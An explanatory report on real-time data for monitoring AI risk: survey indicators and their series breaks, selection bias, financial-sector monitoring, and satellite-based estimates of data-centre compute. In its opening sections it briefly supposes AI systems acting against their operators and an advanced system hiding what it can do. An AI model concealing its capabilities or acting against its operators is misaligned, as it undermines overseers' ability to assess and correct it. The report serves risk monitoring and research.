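# Real-time data sources for monitoring AI risk: reliability, coverage and access

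## What an AI risk indicator is and how to judge its data source

A *risk indicator* is a quantity that someone watches because a change in it would alter the estimated chance or size of harm from AI. Criminals or states could use advanced AI systems to break into computer networks or design weapons. The systems could also act against the wishes of the people who run them, or an AI service could fail after banks and hospitals have come to rely on it. Nobody can measure the chance of such events directly, but people can measure things that bear on it, such as the number of AI chips in use, the difficulty of the tasks that AI models complete, or the number of accidents reported in the press.

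Other fields have long monitored risk this way. Central banks track prices monthly, and health agencies count infections weekly. AI has no comparable statistical service. The evidence comes from company accounts, trade records, satellite images, test scores, surveys and news reports. Most of the people who publish it do so for other purposes, so anyone using these numbers has to judge their source.

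AI companies already promise to act on their own risk indicators. Many publish *safety frameworks*, policies that describe how they intend to handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies. It uses "key risk indicator" for a measurable proxy for the level of a risk, and "key control indicator" for a measure of how well the safeguards work. Once the risk indicator reaches a threshold set in advance, the control indicator must have reached its own threshold, and if it cannot, the company should pause development or deployment. Without a threshold, an indicator doesn't commit anyone to act. Thresholds should be based on how much risk a company will accept, and all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining that.

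### From a risk to a data source

Suppose the worry is that AI progress will speed up until laws and safeguards can no longer keep pace. A suitable indicator is the growth of *compute*, the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems, because developers have built stronger models largely by using more of it. Companies rarely publish how much compute they have, so outsiders need a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for one they cannot observe directly. The electrical power of data centres is a natural choice because chipmakers publish how much power their chips draw. Many operators keep their sites' power figures private too, so analysts estimate them from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, which are the data source in this case.

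Each link in this chain rests on an assumption. Compute equals power, times the share of that power that goes to AI chips, times the computation the chips do per watt. If power doubles in a year and the added power runs new chips that do 1.5 times as much per watt as the old ones, compute grows 2.5-fold, but an analyst who treats power as a measure of compute will estimate only a doubling. If half of the new power serves ordinary web hosting instead, compute grows only 1.75-fold, and the same estimate is too high. Errors in the separate factors also combine, so an analyst who knows power to within 20% and computation per watt to within 30% knows their product to within about 36% if the errors are unrelated.

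The link at the top, between new buildings and AI progress, is the weakest, and better images don't strengthen it. Developers can also make progress by finding better training methods, with no new buildings, so the forecast could be wrong even if the satellite count were perfect.

### Leading, lagging and "real time"

Forecasters would use continuous monitoring to revise probabilities, governments to decide when to test a model, restrict an export or warn hospitals about a new kind of attack, and safety researchers to choose which threat to work on next. All of them have reason to want data quickly, because it may not be possible to make AI safe by learning from accidents, as aviation and nuclear power did. Stelling and colleagues give several reasons: some harms could be global or irreversible, AI abilities may improve before safeguards exist, competition encourages developers to rush, and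 an advanced system might hide what it can do.

A yearly report can be far out of date if the quantity it tracks grows quickly. If the report appears three months after the end of the year it covers, its figures are fifteen months old just before the next edition arrives. A quantity that doubles every six months grows 5.7-fold in that time. A monthly series published two weeks after each month ends is never more than about six weeks out of date, and the same quantity grows by 19% in six weeks.

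A *leading* indicator changes before the outcome people care about, and a *lagging* indicator changes after it. Data centre construction is a leading indicator of the training of the models that will run there, while a count of AI accidents is a lagging indicator of the abilities that made those accidents possible. Leading indicators give earlier but less certain warning, because a data centre may stand empty or the plan for it may change.

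We can sometimes check a leading indicator against later data. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks firms whether they use AI and whether they expect to within six months. According to a note by the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to be using AI by the middle of the year, and adoption at the end of June matched. More than 20% expected to use AI in the first half of 2026, but the readings up to 3 May in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) stayed between 17% and 20%.

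"Real time" is a loose term because data can be delayed in two ways. The refresh interval is the time between one release and the next, and *latency* is the time between an event and its appearance in the data. A news feed that refreshes every day may still report an event from last spring. Monthly trade records describe shipments that have already arrived. Quarterly company accounts published four weeks after the quarter closes describe sales that took place, on average, more than ten weeks earlier. A source is real time when both delays together are short compared with the time the indicator takes to change enough to alter a decision. When they are not, analysts make a *nowcast*, an estimate of the present value of something whose official figure is not yet available.

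The Census survey is about as fast as official statistics on AI get. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that the Bureau sends it every two weeks to about 200,000 of 1.2 million businesses, so each firm answers every twelve weeks. The release of 22 October 2026 covered the period ending 4 October, a latency of eighteen days. Averaging six surveys, as Willison did, gives a smoother line, but the average is centred about five weeks earlier than the latest survey. More detailed questions take longer. The Bureau ran an AI supplement from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026 and published the results on 7 May, almost three months after collection ended (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026).

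### Eight tests for a source

Latency is one of eight things to ask about any data source. The right-hand column applies each test to the satellite example.

| Test | What to ask | Where satellite estimates of data-centre power could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does the number move with the risk it stands for? | Power also feeds computers that have nothing to do with AI |
| Measurement error | How far can one reading lie from the true value? | Two analysts may read the same roof differently |
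| Coverage | What share of the thing does the dataset record? | Small sites and rented halls escape the search |
| Latency | How long after an event does it show up? | Cloud hides the site, or a finished hall waits for its chips |
| Revision | How much do published values change later? | A permit that turns up in autumn alters the estimate for spring |
| Continuity | Do definitions and methods stay the same, and will publication go on? | A new formula for cooling equipment shifts every site at once |
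| Incentives | What does the publisher gain from a high or a low figure? | Developers may announce more power than they build |
| Access | Who may see the data, at what price, and can they check the raw material? | The seller of an image may forbid its publication |

Validity comes first, because a precise, timely number is of little use if it measures the wrong thing. Bonney and colleagues' *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper based on the supplement, puts the share of firms that use AI at 18% for the winter of 2025–26. When the same answers are weighted by number of employees, the share rises to 32%, because large firms use AI more. Both numbers are correct, but the weighted one is more relevant to someone who worries that an outage at an AI provider would stop people working.

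*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69% said their firm used AI. But the executives spent an average of 1.5 hours a week using it, and nine in ten reported no effect on jobs or productivity at their firm over the past three years. So even an accurate count of firms that use AI is a weak proxy for how much AI has changed them.

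Publishers' incentives deserve more suspicion than they usually get. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) relays a finding by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that 66% of small firms use AI. The Chamber's report also presents AI as a source of job growth and covers firms' worries about state AI laws. This doesn't make the figure false, but it is a reason to check the questionnaire before using the figure.

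Incentives can also change the behaviour that an indicator measures. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control. In its everyday form, *Goodhart's law* holds that a measure loses its value when people are rewarded for it. If a regulator inspected every data centre above 100 megawatts, developers could build two 90-megawatt sites instead of one larger one, and the count of large sites would fall while compute kept growing. Scores for safety policies have the same weakness. Stelling and colleagues hope that public scoring will push companies to improve, but they acknowledge that they score whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is. A company could therefore move up the ranking by adding paragraphs to its framework. One partial defence is to keep some indicators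 that carry no reward or penalty and watch for when they diverge from the official one.

### Why high coverage does not cure selection bias

*Coverage* is the share of the thing being measured that a dataset records. High coverage reassures people more than it should. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small businesses in August 2026 and found that 86% used AI. All of them had gone through the bank's training programme for entrepreneurs, so the result does not describe small firms in general, as The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) warns. Most readers would suspect this of a survey of a few thousand firms out of millions, but they are less wary of a dataset that records 40% or 80% of what it measures.

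The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out exactly how far such a dataset can mislead. Let $f$ be the share of units that the dataset records, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the quantity across all units, and $\rho$ the correlation, across all units, between the quantity and being recorded. Then

$$\text{recorded mean} - \text{true mean} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

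The proof uses a marker $R$, which equals 1 for each unit in the dataset and 0 for every other unit. The recorded mean is the average of $R$ times the quantity over all units, divided by $f$. The recorded mean minus the true mean is therefore the covariance of $R$ and the quantity, divided by $f$. A covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Dividing that by $f$ gives the square root in the formula. The formula requires the recorded values to be correct, but it doesn't assume random sampling.

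A hypothetical country has 1,000 data-centre sites, with an average power of 50 megawatts and a standard deviation of 40. Analysts have recorded 400 of them. Big sites are easier to find, so the correlation between a site's power and its presence in the dataset is 0.2, which most people would call weak. The error in the recorded average, measured in standard deviations, is this correlation multiplied by $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$, where $f$ is the fraction of sites recorded. With $f = 0.4$, the square root is 1.22 and the error is about 0.24 standard deviations, or 10 megawatts. The recorded sites therefore average 60 megawatts, and scaling up to all 1,000 sites gives an estimate of 60 gigawatts when the true total is 50.

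The typical error of a small random sample of $n$ sites is roughly $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.24 standard deviations for about 17 sites (16, with Meng's correction for a finite population). The 400 recorded sites therefore give an estimate no more accurate than a random sample of that size would. The analysts would not notice, because the textbook formula for a random sample of 400 gives them a margin of about 3 megawatts either way, while the actual error is 10. If they found another 400 sites and the correlation stayed at 0.2, the error would fall to 4 megawatts, about the same as for a random sample of 91.

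In survey data from the 2016 US election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. Even a correlation that small makes the answers of 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. For a given correlation, the error relative to that of a random sample of the same size grows with the square root of the population, which Meng calls the law of large populations. His "big data paradox" is that more data shrink the stated margin of error around a wrong value, so people become surer of a false answer.

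The dataset cannot be used to estimate $\rho$ and correct the error, because it contains only units with $R = 1$. Meng could calculate $\rho$ because the election result provided the true answer. For data centres, the nearest equivalent would be to count every site in one region, using land records and visits if necessary, and compare that count with the sites identified in the images. Applying that region's correlation to the whole country would still be a guess, but a better one than assuming zero.

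A constant bias affects growth rates less than levels. A dataset that overstates average power by 20% every year still gives the right growth rate. But searches improve, and if analysts find more of the existing sites each year and add up what they have found, the total rises even in a year when nobody builds anything. A monitor therefore needs to record when each site opened as well as when an analyst found it.

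### Series breaks and vintages

A *series break* is a change of definition or method after which new values cannot be compared with old ones. The Census survey had a large one in November 2025. From September 2023 to October 2025, it asked firms whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share that said yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research body. The Bureau then broadened the question to AI in "any of its business functions", and the next readings were 17% to 18%.

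Hardly any of that jump came from more firms adopting AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) explains that the old wording left out marketing, administration and finance, where much of the use is. Among EU firms that use AI, 35% use it for marketing and sales and only 21% for production. The narrow question had misled researchers for two years. They saw 5% to 7% of American firms using AI while surveys of workers found 35% to 40%, and several early papers concluded that businesses were slow to adopt it.

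The old and new questions never ran side by side, so it is sensible to draw two lines with a gap between them, as Willison does. Multiplying the old values by 1.7, the size of the jump, would assume that the ratio between the two questions was the same in 2024 as in late 2025, and nothing shows that it was. European data don't supply a usable ratio either. In Europe the any-purpose figure is on average five times the production figure, and applying the European relationship to the American 10% predicts about 45%, but the Bureau found 17%. Giving each version to half the firms for a few rounds would have measured the ratio, at least for that period.

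In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart in which AI use among firms with 250 or more employees slipped from around 14% to 12%, and it looked as if large companies were losing interest. Two months later the Census Bureau changed its survey question, so later figures can't show whether that decline continued. On the new wording, AI use in the same group rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October. According to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, a Census economist had opposed the change because it threw away the trend since 2023. Ramp publishes its own AI adoption index, so it has some interest in the official one's shortcomings, but the Bureau did lose two years of trend data. That is a substantial loss, though it seems justified because the new question is more valid.

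Reported AI use has grown steadily under the new wording. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the rate among all US businesses at 17.3% in the first half of November 2025 and 24.6% in the survey for 21 September to 4 October 2026.

The survey's wording changed again after President Trump ordered federal departments on 29 September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Legal definitions did not change for the time being, as Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?*. From 19 October, the survey question was whether firms used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly AI. In the first results, reported in International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, "yes" fell from 24.6% to 24.2% and "no" from 65.8% to 61.9%, while "do not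 know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%.

Whether adoption appears to have fallen depends on how one treats the firms that did not know. Without them, the share answering "yes" rises from 27.2% to 28.1%. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the confusion. A different group of firms answers in each round, so a fairer comparison would be with the same group's answers twelve weeks earlier.

In a revision, unlike a break, the definition stays the same but the publisher corrects old values as it learns more. Economists have dealt with revisions for decades, because governments publish a first estimate of national output within weeks and keep changing it for years. They call a dataset as it stood on a given date a *vintage*. Dean Croushore and Tom Stark (2001), in *A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, assembled successive vintages of US economic series so that researchers could test a forecasting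 method on the numbers a forecaster would have had at the time. Athanasios Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, found that a standard rule for setting interest rates produces considerably different recommendations when it is applied to the data available at the time instead of the revised data.

Testing an AI forecast on today's data has the same problem. If analysts discover in October that a data centre opened in March, the March total goes up, and a method that predicts later progress from the corrected total will look better than it could have been at the time. The solution is to save a dated copy of every release, along with its definitions, because a later file may not show the wording that respondents saw. When Willison checked the question text in the Bureau's latest file, he found the "super intelligence" version, although every number in the file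 came from firms that had read "artificial intelligence". He put copies of the file and the questionnaire on his own website.

### How financial authorities chose their indicators

The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities, and the G20's South African presidency asked it how they should monitor AI. Its report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), draws on interviews, published data and a survey with 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. The Board started from dangers it had described a year earlier, including dependence on outside suppliers, markets that move together because firms use similar models, cyberattacks and badly governed models, and then looked for numbers that bear on each. It asked that data collection be relevant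 to those dangers, representative of different kinds of institution, aligned with standard definitions where possible, timely, and not too burdensome for the firms that report.

The Board separates direct indicators from proxies. For adoption, the direct indicators are inventories of what institutions use AI for and the share of institutions that use it, by size and purpose. Where authorities cannot collect these, the Board suggests patent applications, job advertisements and spending on technology as proxies. For dependence on suppliers, the indicators cover how many of an institution's AI applications come from outside, which of those are critical, how many critical services rely on one provider, how costly and slow it would be to switch, and how many of the largest institutions are exposed. An application is critical if its failure could seriously impair the institution's viability or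 essential operations. The Board found no usable direct indicator for markets moving together. The closest evidence it cites is a working paper in which trading volume and price swings were associated with ChatGPT outages.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have collected data on the supplier indicators by surveying British financial institutions. Outside suppliers had implemented 17% of the institutions' AI uses in 2022 and 33% in 2024. The three most-named model suppliers' share of all mentions rose from 18% to 44%. The institutions rated only about 16% of the supplier-built uses as highly material. On these figures, dependence on suppliers is growing quickly but is still mostly confined to less important uses, although the institutions rated the importance themselves.

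The data problems reported to the Financial Stability Board closely match the tests above. Authorities define AI differently. When banks buy a model and modify it, some report it as a supplier's product and others as their own, so the data behind the supplier indicators are inconsistent. Many surveys are voluntary, which introduces selection bias, and most AI suppliers are outside the supervisors' reach. Surveys alone may not show whether a service is critical, because judging that requires detailed knowledge of how the bank works.

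The other difficulty is speed. Fewer than half of the authorities collect monitoring data every year, and none collects it more often. The Board mentions the fortnightly Census survey as one of the fastest sources, but it covers the largest financial institutions unevenly, and it includes so many small firms that their answers can hide what the large ones do. For now, the data supervisors have on the firms they most need to monitor may be a year old or more.

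## Counting compute at data centres from satellite images, permits and power records

AI chips run in large buildings that satellites can photograph. The buildings' owners need permits from local officials, and nearly all of them eventually want a connection to the public grid. Outsiders can use the images, permits and power records to estimate how much compute a site holds, even if the owner publishes nothing. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, does this for a free public database. On 30 November 2026 the database listed 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of *IT power*, the power used by the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI provides a spreadsheet of the calculations for each site, so anyone can check them.

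### Finding a site

Epoch AI's analysts usually first learn of a data centre from company announcements, news reports, other databases or social media, according to its *Methodology*. For example, the New York Times alerted them to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. They searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of newly cleared land, and recognised the buildings on it because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

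The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained image analyst who also worked on Epoch's database, warns that data centres may look too generic to find without a tip. Once analysts have a location, they look for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation to distinguish a data centre from a warehouse of the same size, which has loading bays and trucks instead.

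Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels ten metres wide, which is fine enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels of 30 centimetres or less. A recent high-resolution image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so monitoring a hundred sites every month requires a large budget.

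Permits provide information that satellite images don't. Data centres keep diesel generators for power cuts, and owners normally need an air-quality permit for them because they pollute the air. The application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each, and often includes blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Owners have often bought enough backup to cover a site's peak demand, so the generators' total capacity gives a quick estimate of the site's power. But the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup than that, and Epoch AI checks the permits against other evidence.

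A permit also records what an owner may build, which can differ from what is there. At its Colossus site in Memphis, the AI company xAI (now SpaceXAI) had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. Aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. The company removed the extra ones after public complaints, and the Federation of American Scientists counted 12 in a satellite image from October.

### From fans to megawatts

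Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much computing a building can support. Epoch's analysts collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and worked out how capacity depends on the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor area. They then calculate

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

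The overhead accounts for the heat that the cooling units also remove from lighting and power supplies. To estimate the whole facility's power, the analysts multiply IT power by 1.2 for giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for everyone else, unless they have better evidence for a site.

One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this the model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the same building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, every three gallons per minute provide 4,396 watts of cooling, so this flow corresponds to 211.7 megawatts, within 1% of the model's estimate.

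### From megawatts to chips

The step from power to chips is a division:

$$\text{chip quantity} = \frac{\text{IT power}}{\text{chip power} \times \text{server overhead} \times \text{IT overhead}}$$

Chip power is the rated power of one AI chip. The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the same server, and the IT overhead covers the remaining computing equipment in the building. For chips from makers other than Nvidia, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74, taken from the specifications of an Nvidia system.

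A hypothetical site with 100 megawatts of IT power, chips rated at 1,000 watts and a combined overhead of 1.74 would hold about 57,000 chips, since each chip would account for 1,740 watts. If the power estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the chip count would be between 41,000 and 80,000.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match them in peak 8-bit performance:

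$$\text{H100-equivalents} = \frac{\text{chip quantity} \times \text{8-bit operations per second per chip}}{1.979 \times 10^{15}}$$

Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that speed for the H100, but only for calculations that skip zeros in a fixed pattern. Most large training runs probably don't use this shortcut, so Epoch halves the figure. If each chip at the invented site performs 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, the site has about 145,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 104,000 to 203,000 from the same uncertainty about power.

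That range assumes the analyst has identified the right chip. If the chips are an older type that does half as much per watt, the correct figure at 100 megawatts is about 73,000, which is below the bottom of the range. Where companies don't disclose the type, the analysts infer it from separate estimates of which chips the owner had acquired a quarter earlier. According to Epoch AI's *Records*, the database marks whether each chip type and count comes from a company or from an estimate. It makes sense to analyse the two groups separately.

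A few large sites show how much the chip type matters. The last column is listed compute divided by listed power. The figures are from Epoch AI, with those for the Chinese site taken from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
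| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,209 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 476 |

New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less compute, and a megawatt at Abilene supports 2.6 times as much compute as a megawatt at Horinger. Anyone who compares countries or companies by megawatts alone will get some of the rankings wrong.

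The H100-equivalent measures peak speed in one number format, which suits training better than *inference*, the running of finished models for users. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) estimates that 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. H100-equivalents therefore understate the growth in how many agents could work at once.

### How accurate the estimates are

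In two cases Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity of a site, and its model's estimates were almost exactly right. Where Epoch had some other reference value, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value. Further analysis suggests that 80% of Epoch's IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value.

These are good results for a method that counts fans in satellite images, but they probably overstate its accuracy a little. The errors were larger until the analysts adjusted the model using the same reference data. Some of the reference values are also estimates, calculated from the number of chips. Product specifications show that much larger errors are possible, because the same unit can deliver between half and twice the predicted cooling, depending on how the operator runs it. The analysts haven't seen errors that big in practice. Publishing estimates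 for new sites and later comparing them with metered power would be a fair test.

Errors in the estimates for individual sites partly cancel in the total, but only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose there are 100 sites of equal size, each estimate has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the errors are independent, the total has an 80% chance of being within about 3%. Covering more sites doesn't reduce errors that all sites share, such as those from a wrong cooling overhead. If shared errors make up half of the variance, the total has an 80% chance of being within only a factor of 1.27.

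Abilene is the best-documented case. The company Crusoe built the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI found six figures for total facility power per building, some reported directly and others calculated from cooling equipment or chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the analysts settled on 147.

This choice fits a later statement by an Oracle executive, who told investors in September 2026 that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer, with a combined 618 megawatts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* points out that this is 103 megawatts per building, the same IT power that Crusoe had reported earlier. Facility power of 147 megawatts is 1.43 times as much, close to the usual assumption of 1.4. The match is reassuring, but Oracle and Crusoe work on the same project and may both have been quoting one design figure.

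The worst published error came from Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. The analysts mistook its air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and their model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed the mistake because that was far too much for a building of that size. A similar mistake that inflated an estimate by 50% would look plausible, and they might never catch it unless a second source gave a different figure.

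### When a building starts to count

Knowing how much compute a building can hold is of limited use without knowing when the chips start running, and companies' announcements are a poor guide to this. Khazna, a data-centre builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman site were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed that parts of the foundations were still missing, and the frame was only nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". But the opening date also slipped, from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for a first phase.

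Satellite images show when a roof is finished but not the racks inside, so the analysts rely on small clues. For the first building at Abilene, they knew that Oracle had begun delivering chips in June 2025, and they assumed that installing 50,000 of them would take three months. In a September image, cars were neatly parked beside that building, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded the second. They dated the start of full operation to 26 September. In China, they look for coloured streaks on cooling towers, which appear if the fans are turning when the satellite takes the picture.

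The evidence for the last two buildings at Abilene is weaker. According to Epoch AI, Building 8 looked roughly the same in March 2026 as Building 3 had in September 2025. Building 3 started operating about seven months after September, so the analysts assumed that Building 8 would be running by early November. On 1 November they added both remaining buildings to the current total, although their newest high-resolution image was from 27 July and Oracle had given no opening date. A quarter of the site's listed compute, about 255,000 H100-equivalents, was therefore a nowcast. The estimate also depends on when Building 3 opened. It assumes April, but the same record gives 23 May, which would move Building 8's opening to late November.

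Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the compute of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace it grows by 37% in 14 weeks, so using a 14-week-old satellite image without correcting for growth can cause about as large an error as the factor of 1.4 in the power estimate.

Forecasts for future dates are less accurate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Abilene would reach one gigawatt of facility power in July 2026. That takes seven buildings, and Oracle had delivered only six by 10 September. The same post forecast 1.4 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 in 2026, and the database now lists 1.475 million. Companies can also pause construction, as Microsoft did with the second phase at Fairwater in January 2025.

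The published figures change quickly. Epoch AI put the IT power of Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts on 27 November 2026 and at 1,246 megawatts three days later. Over the same three days, the total for all sites rose from 15.1 to 15.7 gigawatts. An automatic log, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, records additions and major changes. On 6 November, for example, the estimate for Horinger fell from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents.

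### Coverage and blind spots

Coverage has improved a great deal in under two years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) describes a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers, compiled from company announcements and other public records, and estimates that it covered 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025. Epoch AI's data-centre database launched in November 2025 with 13 sites in the United States. These had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide, a share Epoch AI gives as about 15%. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites, and its estimated share had risen to 44%.

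For 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its records cover 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide largely because nobody has a count of all the AI compute in the world. Epoch AI divides the compute it has found by an estimate of all AI chips sold, which is based on company accounts and other financial evidence. If the recorded amount were exact, the interval would imply a world total of 1.3 to 3.3 times that amount.

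The share of real compute that the database records tripled between the launch and December 2026, so recorded compute grew about three times as much as the real stock. Sorting the sites by opening date removes much of this distortion, but it doesn't help with older sites that nobody has found. The database also deliberately leaves out most sites that opened before 2024.

Sites under 100 megawatts are the most obvious gap in coverage. They attract less news and take up less land, but there are many of them, and together they could hold a lot of compute.

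Coverage also varies by country. Many American counties publish permits online, though practices differ, but in many other countries the analysts have no such documents. For Horinger, in China, they pieced together the timeline from images, a local government notice and a report that about 76% of the area's racks were in use. They multiplied the planned number of chips by this percentage, although it may not apply to Huawei's buildings. The result is much less certain than the estimate for Abilene, although China is the country for which many governments would most like a reliable figure.

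The cooling model also fails for some buildings. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans on the outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat per square metre. For now, a search based on visible cooling tends to undercount the compute of Amazon, one of the largest owners.

Even a perfect estimate of a building's compute does not show who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, and the terms for a given site are often secret. Epoch AI names the owner of the chips for 86 of 96 sites but the users for only 71, and it labels each entry as confident, likely or speculative. This is a serious limitation for safety, because a government that wants to know which developer is about to train a much larger model needs to know who uses the chips more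 than who owns them.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of compute, because they don't show the number of chips, their type or the power they draw. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that the images don't show the chips, but considers them valuable for checking construction and making broad estimates of capacity. Evidence since then mostly supports the Federation's view for very large sites. Heim and Pilz are still right about power in use, because the average site consumes only 60–80% of its capacity, according to Epoch AI, and the number of cooling units is the same whether the chips are busy or idle.

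### Grid queues as an early signal

Developers usually ask a utility or grid operator for power long before anyone clears land, so the lists of these requests, known as *interconnection queues*, could give the earliest warning of new compute. Epoch AI cites the example of the grid operator MISO, which in 2024 reported new electricity demand, much of it from large data centres.

Grid connection requests can overstate planned construction because a request costs little compared with the value of getting power early. A developer who plans a single 500-megawatt site may apply in three places and build wherever approval comes first, which puts 1,500 megawatts in the queues. Others apply before they have land, money or a customer, hoping to sell a site that already has a grid connection. As waiting times grow, developers have more reason to apply early and file several requests, so a queue can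 lengthen even if their building plans haven't changed.

Requests to connect to the Texas grid stood at about 474 gigawatts in August 2026. The 99 sites in Epoch's database, spread over several countries, have a total facility capacity of 20.4 gigawatts. If developers built only 5% of the Texas queue, they would add more than that. Some of the requests are also not for data centres. The queue total is close to worthless as an estimate of future compute, and even its growth rate is hard to interpret.

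Individual requests are more useful. A request becomes credible when the same developer buys land, applies for an air-quality permit or signs a connection contract, and duplicates are easier to spot when company names are public. Analysts could also calculate a conversion rate by recording how many of one year's requests led to a working site, though an old rate may be too high for a queue that has since filled with speculators.

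Some compute is also missing from grid-connection queues, because developers in a hurry install gas turbines on site and connect to the grid later. Abilene and Colossus both have such turbines. Air-quality permits are a better early signal than queues for these sites.

### From a site to a single model

Many proposed rules for AI depend on *training compute*, the total number of calculations used to train one model. It is tempting to read this off the largest data centre, but the capacity of a site is a rate, and training compute is an amount. To get from one to the other, an analyst needs

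$$\text{training compute} = \text{peak operations per second} \times \text{share of chips used} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{duration}$$

where utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually reach. Abilene has a listed peak of 2.02 × 10²¹ operations per second. If a developer used the whole site for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the run would take about 6.3 × 10²⁷ operations. If it used a quarter of the chips for 60 days at 30%, the run would take about 7.9 × 10²⁶, an eighth as much. Satellite images of the site could look exactly the same in both cases.

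The smaller run is realistic because a data centre can handle many jobs at once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) calculates that a developer with one million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at the same time. Developers also run models for customers on the same kind of chips, and in 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments instead of final training runs.

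A training run can use more compute than a single site's capacity suggests, because developers can train for longer or link several sites. Pilz and colleagues expected power shortages to push companies towards training across several locations. In November 2025 Epoch AI projected that, if trends continued, the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, far more than any site in the database now has.

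Training compute is easier to estimate when developers publish a model's number of parameters and amount of training data. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training data. Developers of closed models generally keep both numbers secret, so outsiders have to estimate compute from the hardware, without knowing what share of it was used, how heavily or for how long. Even identifying the hardware is difficult. The dataset of Pilz and colleagues contained only about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs.

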